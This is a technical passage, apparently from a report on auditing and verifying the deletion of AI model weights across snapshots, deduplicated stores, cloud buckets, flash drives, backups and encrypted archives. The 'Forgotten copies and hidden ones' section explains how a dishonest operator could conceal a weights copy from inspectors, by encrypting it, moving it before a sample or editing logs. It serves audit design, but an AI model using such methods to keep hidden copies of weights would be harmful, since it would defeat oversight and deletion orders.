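| "used" for Monday's snapshot | almost 0 |
| "used" for Tuesday's snapshot | almost 0 |
| "referenced" for each snapshot | 2 TB |
| "usedbysnapshots" for the file system | 2 TB |

If the administrator destroys Monday's snapshot because it seems empty, the "used" figure for Tuesday's jumps from almost nothing to 2 TB. Oracle's *ZFS Read-Only Native Properties* also describes this effect. The better figure is "usedbysnapshots", the space that destroying all of the file system's snapshots would free. Adding up the "used" figures can give a total that is too low, while adding up the "referenced" figures gives one that is too high, because 30 daily snapshots of the file would come to 60 TB.

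Clones cause the same problem, because the "used" figure for a clone leaves out the data it shares with the snapshot it came from. Someone could read all 2 TB through a clone that appears to take up no space.

Btrfs, another copy-on-write file system, has two ways of accounting for space, which give different results. Its quota groups record how much data a subvolume (a file system within the file system) can reach and how much of that is exclusive to it. Its simple quotas are faster and attribute each piece of data to the subvolume that first wrote it. Btrfs' *Quota groups* works through an example with a writable snapshot. The table below lists the figures for the original, then the snapshot, omitting 16 KiB of overhead.

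| Step | Exclusive space under quota groups | Space charged under simple quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Write 1 GiB to the original | 1 GiB | 1 GiB |
| Take a snapshot | 0 and 0 | 1 GiB and 0 |
| Overwrite 512 MiB in the snapshot | 512 MiB and 512 MiB | 1 GiB and 512 MiB |
| Delete everything in the original | 0 and 1 GiB | 512 MiB and 512 MiB |

At the end, the original subvolume is empty and a full GiB is readable through the snapshot. Under simple quotas, however, half of that GiB still counts against the original, and would still count against it even if someone deleted the original. An auditor who didn't know this rule would look in the original for half a GiB of files that aren't there.

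The administrator can get a more useful figure by putting a subvolume and all its snapshots into one quota group. The group's exclusive space is the amount that deleting all of them would free. Adding an existing subvolume to a group requires a rescan of everything in it. The Btrfs command manual advises against turning on quotas without a plan to use them, because they slow the system down. Many machines may therefore not have these figures.

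In S3, deleting a file can increase the object count. If a bucket, the top-level container for objects, has versioning on and holds only the 2 TB weights file, an ordinary listing shows it as empty after a developer deletes the file. But the bucket's size stays at 2 TB, and its object count rises from one to two. AWS's *Why is there a discrepancy in storage and size metrics* explains that the count includes both old versions and the markers that hide them.

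Unfinished uploads are easier to miss. Large files go to S3 in parts, and if an upload of 2,000 parts breaks off after 1,990, those parts can stay in the bucket without appearing in a listing of its objects. They add almost 2 TB to the bucket's size and 1,990 to its object count. An auditor who compares the listing with these totals will notice the discrepancy, but can't tell from the totals what the extra data is or how many of Amazon's disks hold it.

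### Why a reference count is not the number of names

In a system that keeps a reference count for each block, that count can differ widely from the number of names that lead to the block, because a snapshot refers to a file's blocks only indirectly.

The pointers for a large file fill many blocks themselves, so the file system arranges them in a tree. Suppose data blocks are 128 KB and each pointer block holds 1,000 pointers. The 2 TB file then has about 15.6 million data blocks, with 15,625 pointer blocks above them, 16 above those and one at the top. When an administrator takes a snapshot, the system only adds a new reference at or above the top of this tree. It doesn't touch the 15.6 million data blocks, so the snapshot takes almost no time and the blocks' reference counts stay the same.

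In the main pool of the 2 TB example, the file has 93 names, but each data block has a reference count of three, one for each team's saved file. The 90 names in snapshots don't increase this count. The count can also be much higher than the number of names. If a dataset with a single name contains the same block of padding 10,000 times, that block may have a count of 10,000.

To find every file that uses a block, the auditor needs records that map blocks back to files. *Tracking Back References in a Write-Anywhere File System*, by Macko, Seltzer and Smith, presents a way to keep these records. It explains that moving one block can mean updating dozens or even hundreds of pointers in a system with snapshots, clones and deduplication. Rodeh (2010), in *Defragmentation Mechanisms for Copy-On-Write File-systems*, objects that the records take up disk space and memory and need constant updating.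 The developers of Btrfs introduced simple quotas for a similar reason. Counting the trees that refer to each piece of data could slow down writing unacceptably on systems with many snapshots.

Without reverse records, the auditor has to check every recipe and snapshot for the target's blocks. This finds all the target's names in the pool, but to find a file that has lost all its names, the auditor has to search for stored blocks that no file or snapshot refers to. Botelho and colleagues designed their sanitisation method for this kind of problem and reduced the memory it takes to between 2.54 and 2.87 bits per reference. For a pool with 250 billion references, that is at most 90 GB, compared with 5 TB for a plain list of 20-byte hashes.

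### Places outside the walk

Even a perfect search of the storage pools leaves out files that people and programs have put elsewhere.

| Place | How the weights get there |
|---|---|
| Local disks of serving machines | Operators load a model from a nearby disk, and the files can stay there after the job ends. |
| Container images | Some teams build the weights into the package that contains the serving software. Compression can hide them from a search by hash. |
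| Crash dumps | When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to a file for debugging. |
| Staging areas | Conversion and transfer jobs write temporary files and sometimes fail before removing them. |
| Detached disks | Engineers pull drives from old servers and keep them as spares. |
| Tapes | Operators store them offsite, and only a test restore shows what a tape really contains. |
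| The cloud provider's replicas | The provider copies data between its own disks and sites, while the customer sees one object. |

If each of the 50 serving groups in the 2 TB example keeps the weights on a local disk, that adds 50 physical copies to the 14 in the pools and on tape. These disk copies survive a power cut, unlike the copies in the processors' memory.

*Assured Deletion in the Cloud* (Ramokapane, Rashid and Such, 2016) examined where data remains in OpenStack, an open-source system for running a cloud. When a customer started a virtual machine, OpenStack copied the machine's disk image from a central store to the host's local disk. If an administrator later moved the machine to another host, some data could remain on the old one, and OpenStack had no feature to check for it. When an operation failed halfway, the provider could not guarantee that the data involved was gone. If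 delayed deletion was switched on, a deleted image disappeared from the customer's view but stayed on the system for another seven days by default.

OpenStack can also send data to another company's cloud, where the provider cannot check a deletion if the connection between the two systems fails. Ramokapane and colleagues' list of places where data might remain is still a good guide to where to look. But they worked from OpenStack's documentation and design, so they could not show how often data remains, and the software may have changed in the ten years since.

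### How often deletion misses something

Facebook has measured how often deletion leaves data behind in a very large system. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework that manages deletion across the company's databases. When a user deletes a photo, its comments and tags should be deleted too. These may be on other servers or in other databases, and Facebook's main databases did not check whether references to data stored elsewhere were still valid. Developers therefore had to specify what should happen on deletion for each type of link between data items.

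For part of the period between April and July 2019, Instagram developers could create new link types without giving instructions for deletion. They created 70 and forgot to write deletion code for 56 of them. Developers did much better when the framework required instructions. An expert who reviewed 334 of these instructions found only eight wrong, although at Facebook's scale that error rate still meant about two mistakes a day.

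From May 2018 to April 2019, DELF's automated scans found 3,266 cases in which developers had failed to handle the deletion of a link type, and every one left data behind. In one case, Facebook kept a list of the pages each user had recently viewed and correctly deleted it with the user's account. Developers then reused the link type for page administrators, whose accounts were deleted by different code, so their lists remained after their accounts were gone.

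Some deletions also got stuck. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues looked at about 12 billion deletions that finished on 31 July 2019. Of these, 86% took at most 45 seconds and 99.99999% took at most 90 days, so roughly a thousand took longer. One account deletion stalled for 45 days until engineers fixed two faults. The sample excludes deletions that never finished.

DELF copies the data it deletes to an encrypted log and keeps it there for 90 days so that engineers can undo mistakes. Separate backups may also hold the data for up to 90 days. An auditor who arrives a week after a deletion should expect to find both copies.

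Searching backups for particular files can take far longer than the audit procedure suggests. In 2018, Facebook discovered that a bug had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. Even though everyone involved wanted to find the data, more than ten teams took 70 days to recover the videos from backups, partly because each video was stored in many pieces and the engineers had no accessible record of which pieces belonged together.

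These rates apply to links between database records, so they can't be used to estimate how many copies of a weights file an audit would miss. A 2 TB file is much harder to overlook than a list of recently viewed pages. But the cause of many of the omissions probably applies to weights files too. If engineers write a cleanup script for one training pipeline and later reuse that pipeline's storage code in another, the script may not cover the new pipeline's checkpoints.

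### Inspecting a sample of drives

When there are too many drives to read, an inspector can check a random sample. Let *N* be the number of drives, *n* the number inspected and *k* the number that hold some part of the file. The chance of picking at least one of those *k* drives is about

*P* = 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>

as long as *k* is small compared with *N*. Suppose the inspector checks 1,000 of 10,000 drives, and the file is either whole on one drive or split into ten fragments plus four extra ones on 14 drives.

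| What the inspector could recognise | Chance of finding it in 1,000 drives | Drives needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A whole copy on one drive | 10% | 9,500 |
| Any of 14 fragments on 14 drives | 77% | about 1,900 |
| Only the ten original fragments | 65% | about 2,600 |

The last row matters because the four extra fragments are calculated from the original, and their bytes match nothing in the weights file. To recognise them, the inspector has to run the same calculation on the original with the same settings. The inspector can't rely on the sample containing enough fragments to rebuild the file, because the chance of picking ten or more of the 14 drives is less than one in ten million.

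Encryption prevents an inspector from recognising even a fragment, because an encrypted weights file looks like random bytes, as does every other encrypted file. ZFS shows whether the key to an encrypted file system is currently loaded, so a cooperative operator can load any missing keys and let the inspector search. Without the keys, the inspector may read all 10,000 drives and learn only that some contain unexplained data.

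A clean sample supports only a weak upper limit on the number of drives with a copy. If the inspector checks 1,000 drives for whole, readable copies and finds none, the formula gives 95% confidence that no more than 28 drives have one. To rule out even a single copy with the same confidence, the inspector has to check 9,500 drives.

All of this assumes the list of 10,000 drives is complete. If the copy is on an unlisted drive, no sample from the list will find it.

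### Forgotten copies and hidden ones

A copy left behind by an honest operator is usually much easier to find than these figures suggest. A large storage system normally cuts the 2 TB file into many pieces before adding the extra fragments, and spreads each piece over a different set of drives. Cutting it into 2,000 pieces of 1 GB, with 14 fragments for each, produces 28,000 fragments. If the system places them at random, about 94% of the 10,000 drives hold at least one, so inspecting two or three drives will almost certainly reveal a fragment. The operator can also supply keys, genuine logs and the names of engineers who might have kept an export.

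Someone who wants to hide a copy would put the whole file on one drive, which lowers the chance of discovery in the 1,000-drive inspection to 10%. Encrypting it lowers the chance to almost nothing. If the inspector announces the sample in advance, the operator can also move the file. Moving 2 TB takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so the inspector should choose the drives only after they have been disconnected. ZFS runs on the operator's own machines, so an operator who can change the software can leave a snapshot off the list that auditors request and remove the matching lines from the logs.

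The research on deletion tends to assume good faith. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious developers. Ramokapane and colleagues treat honest and dishonest cloud providers as separate problems, and for dishonest ones they mostly recommend that customers encrypt their data before uploading it. For honest providers, they suggest verifying the number of copies before and after a deletion, using protocols in which a provider proves that it still has the data. Such a protocol can reveal a copy that the provider forgot to delete, but a provider that wants to hide a copy can deliberately fail the test so that it appears not to have the data.

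When an employee hides a copy from an honest company, the company still controls the device list and the logs. If the employee can't alter them, the logs show the extra 2 TB read even if the copy is encrypted on a drive at home. An audit can then show that a copy may have left the building, but not how many more the employee has made since.

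## Deleting a file whose blocks are shared

A company that has found all its copies of a model and wants to get rid of them still has to wait weeks or do a lot of extra work. "Deletion" can refer to at least five different events, and months can pass between the first and the last.

| Event | What changes | Who can still get the data |
|---|---|---|
| Access withdrawn | Users can no longer open the file or query the model | The operator, at any time |
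| Name removed | The file disappears from its folder | Anyone who can open a snapshot, a backup or another name |
| Last reference gone | No file or snapshot points to the blocks any more | Someone who reads the disks directly |
| Space reclaimed | The system may write new data over the blocks | The same person, until new data arrives |
| Medium sanitised | The bytes are gone from the device | Nobody, up to a stated level of effort |

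MeriTalk reported that on 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, and Anthropic said this effectively forced it to disable the models for everyone. It later restored service, so it must have kept the weights. A customer who tried to use Fable 5 on 13 June could not have told whether Anthropic had deleted every copy of the weights or none.

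Instructions to delete a file sometimes require only removing its name. After WikiLeaks published classified US documents, a Defense Department memo told staff who found them on unclassified computers to delete them with Shift+Delete. According to FAS's *DoD Takes Flexible View on Deleting Wikileaks Docs*, this removes a file from the directory and bypasses the Recycle Bin, but leaves the file on the hard drive. The department often requires more thorough erasure when classified files end up on the wrong computer, but it presumably saw little point in that for documents anyone could read online.

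### The 2 TB file after its deletion

Suppose the company with the 2 TB weights file deletes it from all three folders on day 0, just after that day's snapshot and weekly tape backup. It then lets its normal schedules run. The table leaves out the machines that serve the model, which have to erase their own disks.

| Day | Event | Names left | Physical copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company removes the file from the live folders, and the mirror follows | 192 | 14 |
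| 7 | A new backup overwrites the oldest tapes | 147 | 11 |
| 14 | The same again | 102 | 8 |
| 21 | The same again | 57 | 5 |
| 28 | The last tapes with the file expire | 12 | 2 |
| 30 | The last snapshots with the file expire at both sites | 0 | 2 |
| 35 | A collection cycle marks the blocks as free | 0 | 2, until new data overwrites them |

The company could speed this up by destroying the snapshots and tapes on day 0. But a snapshot is read-only, so nobody can delete a single file from it. The company would have to destroy all 30 snapshots at both sites, and every other team would lose the chance to recover last week's work. Many operators therefore prefer to let old copies expire.

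How much of the file survives after day 35 depends on how much new data is written to the disks. Suppose each site has 400 TB of free space, writes 10 TB a day to randomly chosen parts of it, and frees as much as it writes. Each day's writing then destroys 2.5% of what is left of the file. After another 90 days, about 10% of its blocks survive at each site, and someone with the disks from both sites could recover about 19% of the file, or 390 GB. By the strict definition there has been no physical copy for months, since nobody can rebuild the whole file, but an order that covers any part of the weights would still not be satisfied.

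In a rented cloud, the provider's deletion schedule may start only after the customer's ends. If the customer's ends on day 30, a provider that used OpenStack's default delay of seven days would remove the data from its live systems on day 37. If it also kept backups for 90 days, as Facebook did, they would expire on day 127. The customer can't see any of this, so a contract that promises deletion should also state how long the provider's replicas and backups last.

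Backup software can shorten the wait for copies under its control. Commvault (2022), which sells such software, describes how an administrator can search the backup store for a sensitive item and delete it from all the copies the software manages. Sanitising the disks or tapes is a separate step, which Commvault recommends only if the incident requires it.

### How Data Domain erases dead blocks

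A garbage collection cycle exists to recover space. *The Logic of Physical Garbage Collection in Deduplicating Storage*, by Douglis, Duggal and colleagues, describes two ways of running one in a commercial system, by working through the files or by reading the underlying data in the order it lies on disk. In either case, there is little reason to rewrite a container of several megabytes to recover one dead block of 8 KB, even though that block may hold the secret that someone has to erase.

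Botelho and colleagues designed a method for this purpose for Data Domain, the deduplicating backup system whose write procedure appears earlier. Data Domain's manufacturer, EMC, also patented the method. The patent, *Memory efficient sanitization of a deduplicated storage system using a perfect hash*, describes a typical case in which someone emails top-secret information to a system that lacks the clearance for it. The administrator must then restore the system to the state it would be in if the data had never been there. If a backup ran in the meantime, the administrator must do the same for the backup server.

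How thoroughly data must be erased depends on the attacker. A casual attacker uses the normal file interface. A more determined one reads raw blocks from the disk, including unallocated ones, and a laboratory attacker examines the medium with special equipment. EMC's patent treats a single overwrite as enough against the first two, but relies on demagnetising or destroying the drives against a laboratory attacker. Even then, the administrator first runs the procedure below to leave a clean, compact pool that the company can copy to new drives before destroying the old ones.

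In an example from the patent, an old file consists of blocks A, B, C, D and E, spread over two containers, with D in one and E in the other. A newer version consists of A, B, C, Y and Z, and because of deduplication the system wrote only Y and Z when saving it. The administrator then deletes the old file and starts the sanitisation.

1. The system notes the last container it has written and records the state of all files at that moment. It also saves any part of its index that is still only in memory.
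2. It reads the hash of every stored block from the index and sets up one bit for each, with the value 0, meaning "dead".
3. It reads the recipes of all remaining files and changes the bit to 1 for every block they list. A, B, C, Y and Z are now live, while D and E remain dead.
4. It checks every container. If a container has even one dead block, the system copies the live blocks to a new container. Here it copies A, B and C.
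5. It overwrites the old containers with zeros or another pattern. It also overwrites places where stray pieces may remain, such as crash dumps and the disk area that the operating system uses as extra memory.

The procedure covers the whole file system at once. Erasing only one file would be just as hard, since the system would first have to determine which of its blocks no other file uses. The procedure also requires the administrator to have removed every name for the file beforehand. If the administrator misses one name for the 2 TB weights file, all its blocks stay live, and the system will copy any that share a container with dead data to new containers.

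#### Fitting the list of live blocks into memory

Step 2 is the difficult one because it needs so much memory. For a pool with 1 PB of data in 8 KB blocks, a plain list of hashes takes 2.5 TB, far more memory than a storage server normally has. Botelho and colleagues reduced this by 98%, to about 45 GB at most.

The system uses a perfect hash function, which assigns each member of a fixed, known set its own position in a table. It can then keep just a description of the function and one bit per position in memory, instead of the 20-byte hashes.

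To find such a function, the system divides the hashes into small groups. For each group, it looks for two numbers, *d*<sub>0</sub> and *d*<sub>1</sub>, that send every hash *x* in the group to a free position:

position = (*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *d*<sub>0</sub>·*f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + *d*<sub>1</sub>) mod *m*

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are ordinary hash functions and *m* is the number of positions, which is somewhat larger than the number of hashes. The system tries (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on until one pair works, and records only that pair's place in the list. It places the largest groups first, while most of the table is still empty. In the patent's example, blocks A, B and C get positions 1, 3 and 2.

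Sanitisation needs an exact answer about whether each block is live, as Botelho and colleagues recognised. A perfect hash function gives one because the index already lists every block that could be checked. A Bloom filter, a more common way of storing a large set compactly, sometimes reports that an item is in the set when it isn't, so some dead blocks would count as live and survive. With an error rate of 1%, about 20 GB of a deleted 2 TB file would stay on the disk, and the filter would need nearly ten bits per block even to reach that rate.

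That advantage disappears if people keep writing to the system during the procedure. Suppose that after step 3, a user saves a new file containing block D. The system finds D in its index and records only a pointer, and step 5 then destroys the block that the new file needs. To prevent this, the sanitiser receives a notice of every incoming duplicate and sets that block's bit to 1. This protects honest users' files, but it also lets anyone prevent the old blocks from being erased by saving the weights again at the right moment.

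If even 45 GB is too much, the system can work through the hashes in several passes. It has to treat each block as live until that block's pass, so a simple version might copy the same containers repeatedly. The method in EMC's patent avoids this by completing all the passes to record which blocks to keep, then copying once.

#### How much the system has to rewrite

The amount of copying depends on how the dead blocks are spread. A container of 4.5 MB holds about 560 blocks of 8 KB, or more if they compress well. Deleting a 2 TB weights file that somebody wrote in one go leaves roughly 444,000 containers full of dead blocks, and the system can overwrite them with hardly any copying. But if 0.5% of all blocks are dead and lie at random throughout the pool, the chance that a container has at least one is

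1 − 0.995<sup>560</sup> ≈ 94%

The system then has to rewrite almost the entire pool to remove one block in 200. The copying alone takes more than five days for a 1 PB pool at 2 GB per second. Erasing individual records from a dataset is more likely to produce this pattern than deleting a whole model.

After a successful run, an honest operator has good reason to say that the pool no longer contains the file, except for blocks shared with other files. The mirror has its own containers, so it needs a separate run. An outsider also has to trust the operator's word that the software did all five steps.

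### Why overwriting a file may leave it intact

For a long time, the usual advice for erasing a file was to write zeros over it before deleting it. This works on an older hard disk with an older file system because the zeros are written exactly where the data was.

On a copy-on-write system, overwriting a file puts the new data in new blocks and leaves the old data where it was. If the system deduplicates fixed-size blocks, overwriting a 2 TB file with zeros stores one block of zeros and about 250 million pointers to it, and none of the old data changes.

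Flash drives have the same problem inside the device, hidden from the file system. *Duplicates also Matter!* (Chen and Chen, 2022) explains why. Flash memory consists of small pages, typically up to 4 KB, grouped into erase blocks of up to 512 KB. A drive must erase a whole block before it can rewrite any page in it, and erasing takes about 1.5 milliseconds, over seven times as long as writing a page. When a program overwrites a file, the drive's controller therefore writes the new version to fresh pages and marks the old ones as invalid. The old pages remain readable to anyone who can access the chips.

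Some of the leftovers are duplicates that no user ever asked for. The controller regularly moves data on its own initiative:

- To free space, it copies the valid pages out of a block that is mostly invalid.
- To spread the wear, it moves data that rarely changes into blocks that have already gone through many erasures.
- When a block becomes unreliable, it copies the contents elsewhere and stops using the block.

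In the first two cases, the controller usually postpones erasing the old block until the drive is idle. In the third, the controller may never erase the block. A secure-deletion tool that destroys only the current version of the data misses the earlier versions.

To find out how many duplicates this produces, Chen and Chen ran recorded workloads from financial systems and web search engines on a simulated 128 GB drive. Each of three runs, with 10 to 14 million reads and writes, produced between 286,000 and 321,000 duplicate pages, or 2.2 to 2.4 GB, a little under 2% of the drive.

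I would not apply this figure directly to model weights. The simulator didn't include unreliable blocks, and the count covers all duplicates created during a run, some of which the drive may have erased later. Operators also write weights files once and then read them thousands of times, unlike bank transactions. That means fewer invalid pages, but wear levelling moves data that never changes, and some controllers also relocate pages that programs read very often.

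For a 2 TB model, such leftovers would mostly be scattered fragments of limited use to a thief. They are much more serious for small secrets, because one 4 KB page can hold 128 encryption keys of 32 bytes, or a patient's complete record. Chen and Chen point out that duplicates therefore also threaten deletion that relies on destroying an encryption key, if the key was stored on flash.

Chen and Chen's own remedy, RedFlash, keeps track of the duplicates. When the controller copies a flash page, it writes the locations of all earlier versions into a small spare area on the new page. If data moves from page 10 to page 17 and then to page 30, page 30 lists both 10 and 17, so the controller can still find page 10 even if it has since erased page 17. To delete the data, the controller follows the list, checks that each page still belongs to the same item, and turns all its bits to zero. Chen and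 Chen report only a small loss of speed. But RedFlash has to run inside the drive's controller, so a company can't simply install it on drives it already owns.

### The US guideline on sanitisation

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published as NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, is the current US guideline on erasing storage media and replaced a version from 2014. It defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so any claim of success should specify how much effort the attacker is assumed to make.

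The Chandramouli and Hibbard draft of July 2025, which preceded the final version by two months, distinguishes three methods:

| Method | What it involves | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting everything a user can address, or a factory reset | Someone using the device's normal interface |
| Purge | Special commands that reach the whole device, destruction of the encryption key, or in some cases demagnetising | A state-of-the-art laboratory |
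| Destroy | Melting, burning or otherwise ruining the device | The same, and nobody can use the device again |

The draft gives an example of why clearing is weak on flash. A drive may have 1,024 GB of memory but let the user address only 900 GB, with the rest as a reserve. User data can be anywhere in the full 1,024 GB, so a program that overwrites every address it can reach may still leave data in the remaining 124 GB. Repeating the overwrite adds very little protection, so the draft advises against some older procedures that called for as many as 39 passes.

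Purge commands reach the reserve, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. A tester can check this by writing a recognisable pattern to a drive, running the command, then taking the drive apart and reading the chips. The test ruins the drive, so it is suitable for a sample but not for drives a company wants to keep.

The draft offers far fewer methods for cloud and other virtual storage. The customer can't purge the physical devices because it has no access to them, and the draft does not consider destruction appropriate for virtual storage. Destroying the encryption key "may be the only viable option". The draft advises organisations to understand their options before they put sensitive data on such a system. A company that has already uploaded its weights unencrypted can't erase that copy by destroying a key.

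Revision 2 gives fewer technical instructions than the 2014 version. NIST says in its announcement that the guideline now focuses on how an organisation should run a sanitisation programme. It still covers only key destruction in detail and refers readers to outside standards, such as IEEE 2883, for other techniques. SNIA lists the part of IEEE 2883 on cloud and virtual storage as still in development.

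According to the erasure-software company BitRaser, IEEE 2883 distinguishes between sanitising media, storage and data. Sanitising a medium concerns the data on one device, and sanitising storage concerns a system such as a disk array or a backup store. Sanitising data means eliminating every instance of it, in applications, clouds, archives and backups. An order to destroy a model requires sanitising the data, but most of the practical techniques apply to devices.

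NIST's draft explicitly assumes that an organisation already knows where its information is. It includes a sample certificate for companies to fill in after sanitising their media, but the certificate is evidence only about the drives it lists.

### Backups that nobody can delete early

Some companies use a retention lock, which makes it impossible to delete backups for a set time. Ransomware attackers will try to delete a company's backups before encrypting its files, probably using a stolen administrator password, so the lock must apply to administrators too. As a result, an administrator with a court order to delete the same files cannot do so until the lock expires.

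Suppose the company in the 2 TB example also sends a weekly full backup to a cloud store that locks it for 90 days. The last backup containing the weights dates from day 0, so it stays locked until day 90. If a regulator has given the company 30 days to delete the weights, it will be 60 days late, even if it wants to comply and is willing to pay to remove the backup sooner. Incremental backups make the delay slightly longer. An increment from day 6, locked until day 96, is useless without the full backup from day 0, so the company has to keep the full backup until day 96.

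If the locked backup is in a deduplicating pool, it also prevents every block it refers to from being deleted. A sanitisation run will treat the weights as live data and preserve them, so the company can carry out the whole procedure correctly without erasing any of the model.

A shorter lock reduces the conflict but gives an attacker who got in unnoticed a better chance of waiting it out. The company can also keep a list of deleted files and remove them again after any restore. This stops the weights from returning to the live folders, but doesn't erase them from the backup. Encrypting each model under its own key before the backup is more promising, because the company can destroy the key while the locked bytes stay where they are. (A legal hold, in which a court forbids deletion during a lawsuit, causes a similar conflict, but a court that imposed the hold can lift it.)

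The simplest answer may be to keep finished weights out of locked backups. Backups with many versions are useful for files that change every day, but weights don't change after training. Two disconnected drives in separate safes protect the weights from ransomware about as well as a lock does, and the company can still destroy the drives on the day an order arrives.

A lock makes one part of an audit easier, because the auditor knows that the locked copy will still be there at the next visit and knows the earliest date the company can delete it. But the lock only prevents changes and deletions, so anyone with permission to read the backup can still restore as many copies of the weights as they like to other disks during the 90 days.

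## Deleting data by destroying its encryption key

A company that can't erase a locked backup can still make it unreadable by destroying the encryption key, provided it encrypted the weights before the backup ran. This is usually called cryptographic erasure. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) proposed it for tapes. The system encrypts each file before writing it to tape and later deletes the file by destroying its key, so nobody has to write to the tape again or even find it.

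Let *F* be the file, *K* the key and *C* = *E<sub>K</sub>*(*F*) the ciphertext, or encrypted version. If *F* is stored only as *C*, someone without *K* can learn little more than the file's size, however many copies they have. Destroying every copy of *K* therefore makes all the stored copies unreadable, including blocks in forgotten snapshots and on lost tapes. In the 2 TB example, the company could make all 14 physical copies unreadable by destroying every copy of the 32-byte key, without needing to know how many copies of the file existed.

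Destroying the key deletes the data only if the company never stored the file unencrypted, nobody kept a readable copy, no copy of the key survives, and the cipher resists attack.

### Testing the premises

A company that turns encryption on late fails the first condition. If it encrypts the 2 TB file ten days after saving it, the snapshots from those ten days still contain readable weights. Destroying the key does not change that, and the last of these snapshots does not expire until 30 days later. Temporary files can cause the same problem. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) lists cache remnants and key management flaws among the things that can defeat this kind of deletion even with a strong cipher.

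The condition about plaintext is hard to meet for a model in daily use. Each of the 50 serving groups has readable weights in memory and perhaps on a local disk, and an engineer who can open the file can also save it somewhere else. Key destruction is much better suited to an old checkpoint that nobody has opened since it was archived. Destroying the key does not delete quantised or fine-tuned versions saved under other keys. Reardon, Basin and Capkun (2013) deliberately exclude that problem from *SoK*, their survey of secure deletion, which covers deleting data that the owner can identify but not finding every copy or derivative of some information.

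The cipher is probably the company's smallest risk. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10<sup>51</sup> years on average to find a random 256-bit key. The way the company protected the key matters more. A lost tape may survive for decades, and if it also contains *K*, encrypted with a public-key method that a future quantum computer could break, a thief could one day recover *K* from the tape.

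Copies of the key remain a problem. Tim May raised this objection in October 1996, three months after Boneh and Lipton presented their system, in a message that Back (1996) quotes in *Re*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list. May argued that keys are data too, so the method only moves the problem from one set of data to another, and he offered to bet that many internet providers would back up the disk with the keys. A partial answer is to arrange the keys so that only one of them has to be kept out of backups.

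### Deleting one file among a million

To delete one file without affecting the others, the company needs a separate key for each file. It could keep a million keys in memory that it can reliably erase, but such memory is scarce. It could instead keep one master key there, encrypt all the file keys under it, and store the encrypted list on ordinary disks. But the old master key can still decrypt old backups of the list, so every deletion would require replacing the master key and re-encrypting all the remaining file keys.

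A tree of keys needs far less work. Cachin, Haralambiev and colleagues (2013), in *Policy-based Secure Deletion*, describe a version that goes back to Di Crescenzo and others in 1999. With four files, a root key *R* encrypts two keys, *A* and *B*. Key *A* encrypts the keys of files 1 and 2, and *B* encrypts those of files 3 and 4. To delete file 2, the system does the following:

1. It generates a new root key *R*′ and a new key *A*′.
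2. It encrypts file 1's key under *A*′, and encrypts *A*′ and *B* under *R*′.
3. It saves these three ciphertexts on an ordinary disk, writes *R*′ to the erasable memory and erases *R*.

Old backups still contain file 2's key encrypted under *A*, and *A* encrypted under *R*. With *R* gone, nobody can decrypt *A*, so nobody can recover file 2's key. The table gives the corresponding figures for 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) files.

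| Arrangement | Keys in erasable memory | Keys to encrypt after one deletion | Keys to decrypt before opening a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate file keys | 1,048,576 | 0 | 0 |
| One master key over a flat list | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1 |
| Binary tree | 1 | 39 | 20 |

Cachin and colleagues also wanted companies to be able to delete files by rule, for example everything that belongs to a certain user or expires in a certain year. In their scheme, each attribute, such as a user or an expiry year, has a key, and deleting the attribute means destroying that key. The system splits the key for a group of files into *n* shares, one for each relevant attribute, and encrypts each share under that attribute's key. To make the files unreadable once any *m* of the attributes are deleted, the system requires *n* − *m* + 1 shares to recover the group's key.

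With two attributes, if the deletion rule is "either one", a reader needs both shares, so destroying one key makes the files unreadable. If the rule is "both", a reader needs only one share, so the files stay readable until both keys are destroyed. Rules can be nested, as in one example where files become unreadable only after an auditor has agreed and the company has deleted either the user Alice or the expiry year 2014.

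Cachin and colleagues built a prototype file system for Linux. Its sample set-up has three users, three projects and 100 expiry years, and needs a master key made up of seven keys, plus 201 encrypted keys on ordinary storage. Deriving the key for a read or write takes 8 or 12 operations of AES, the standard cipher, depending on the rule. They found that this takes negligible time compared with encrypting the files themselves.

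The security proof holds even if an attacker sees everything the system ever writes to ordinary storage and obtains the current master key after the deletion. But it assumes that the old master key has been destroyed. The prototype therefore keeps the key in a small partition on a magnetic disk, where new data overwrites old data in place, and nobody may ever back up that partition.

### Versions that share blocks

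Giving each file its own key doesn't work when files share blocks. If version 2 of a dataset reuses most of version 1's blocks, the company can't destroy version 1's key without losing most of version 2. Peterson and Burns considered giving every block its own key, but thought the number of keys would quickly become unmanageable.

They turned each 4 KB block into a ciphertext of the same size plus a stub of 16 bytes. Nobody can read the block without the stub, even with the file's key. The stub isn't secret, so it can stay on the same disk as the data. In the first of their two methods, the system writes a block in four steps:

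1. It encrypts the block with the file's key.
2. From the result and a second secret key, it computes a check value *t*.
3. It encrypts the result again, this time with *t* as the key, and cuts the output into 16-byte pieces *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>m</sub>*.
4. It computes the stub as *x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ … ⊕ *x<sub>m</sub>* ⊕ *t*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

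To read the block, the system combines the stub with all the pieces to recover *t*, then undoes both encryptions. To delete the block, it overwrites the stub. Each version of a file has its own stubs, so when one version is deleted, any blocks it shared with other versions can still be read using those versions' stubs.

Since 256 stubs fit into 4 KB, overwriting one block of stubs deletes 1 MB of data. The stubs for the 2 TB weights file would take up 7.8 GB. In tests on an 80 GB disk, deleting a 67 MB file this way was 200 times faster than overwriting all of it, close to the 256-fold reduction in data overwritten. Writing whole blocks slowed from 12.1 to 10.8 MB per second. Reading slowed more, but mostly because of the test driver, since a version without encryption had the same problem.

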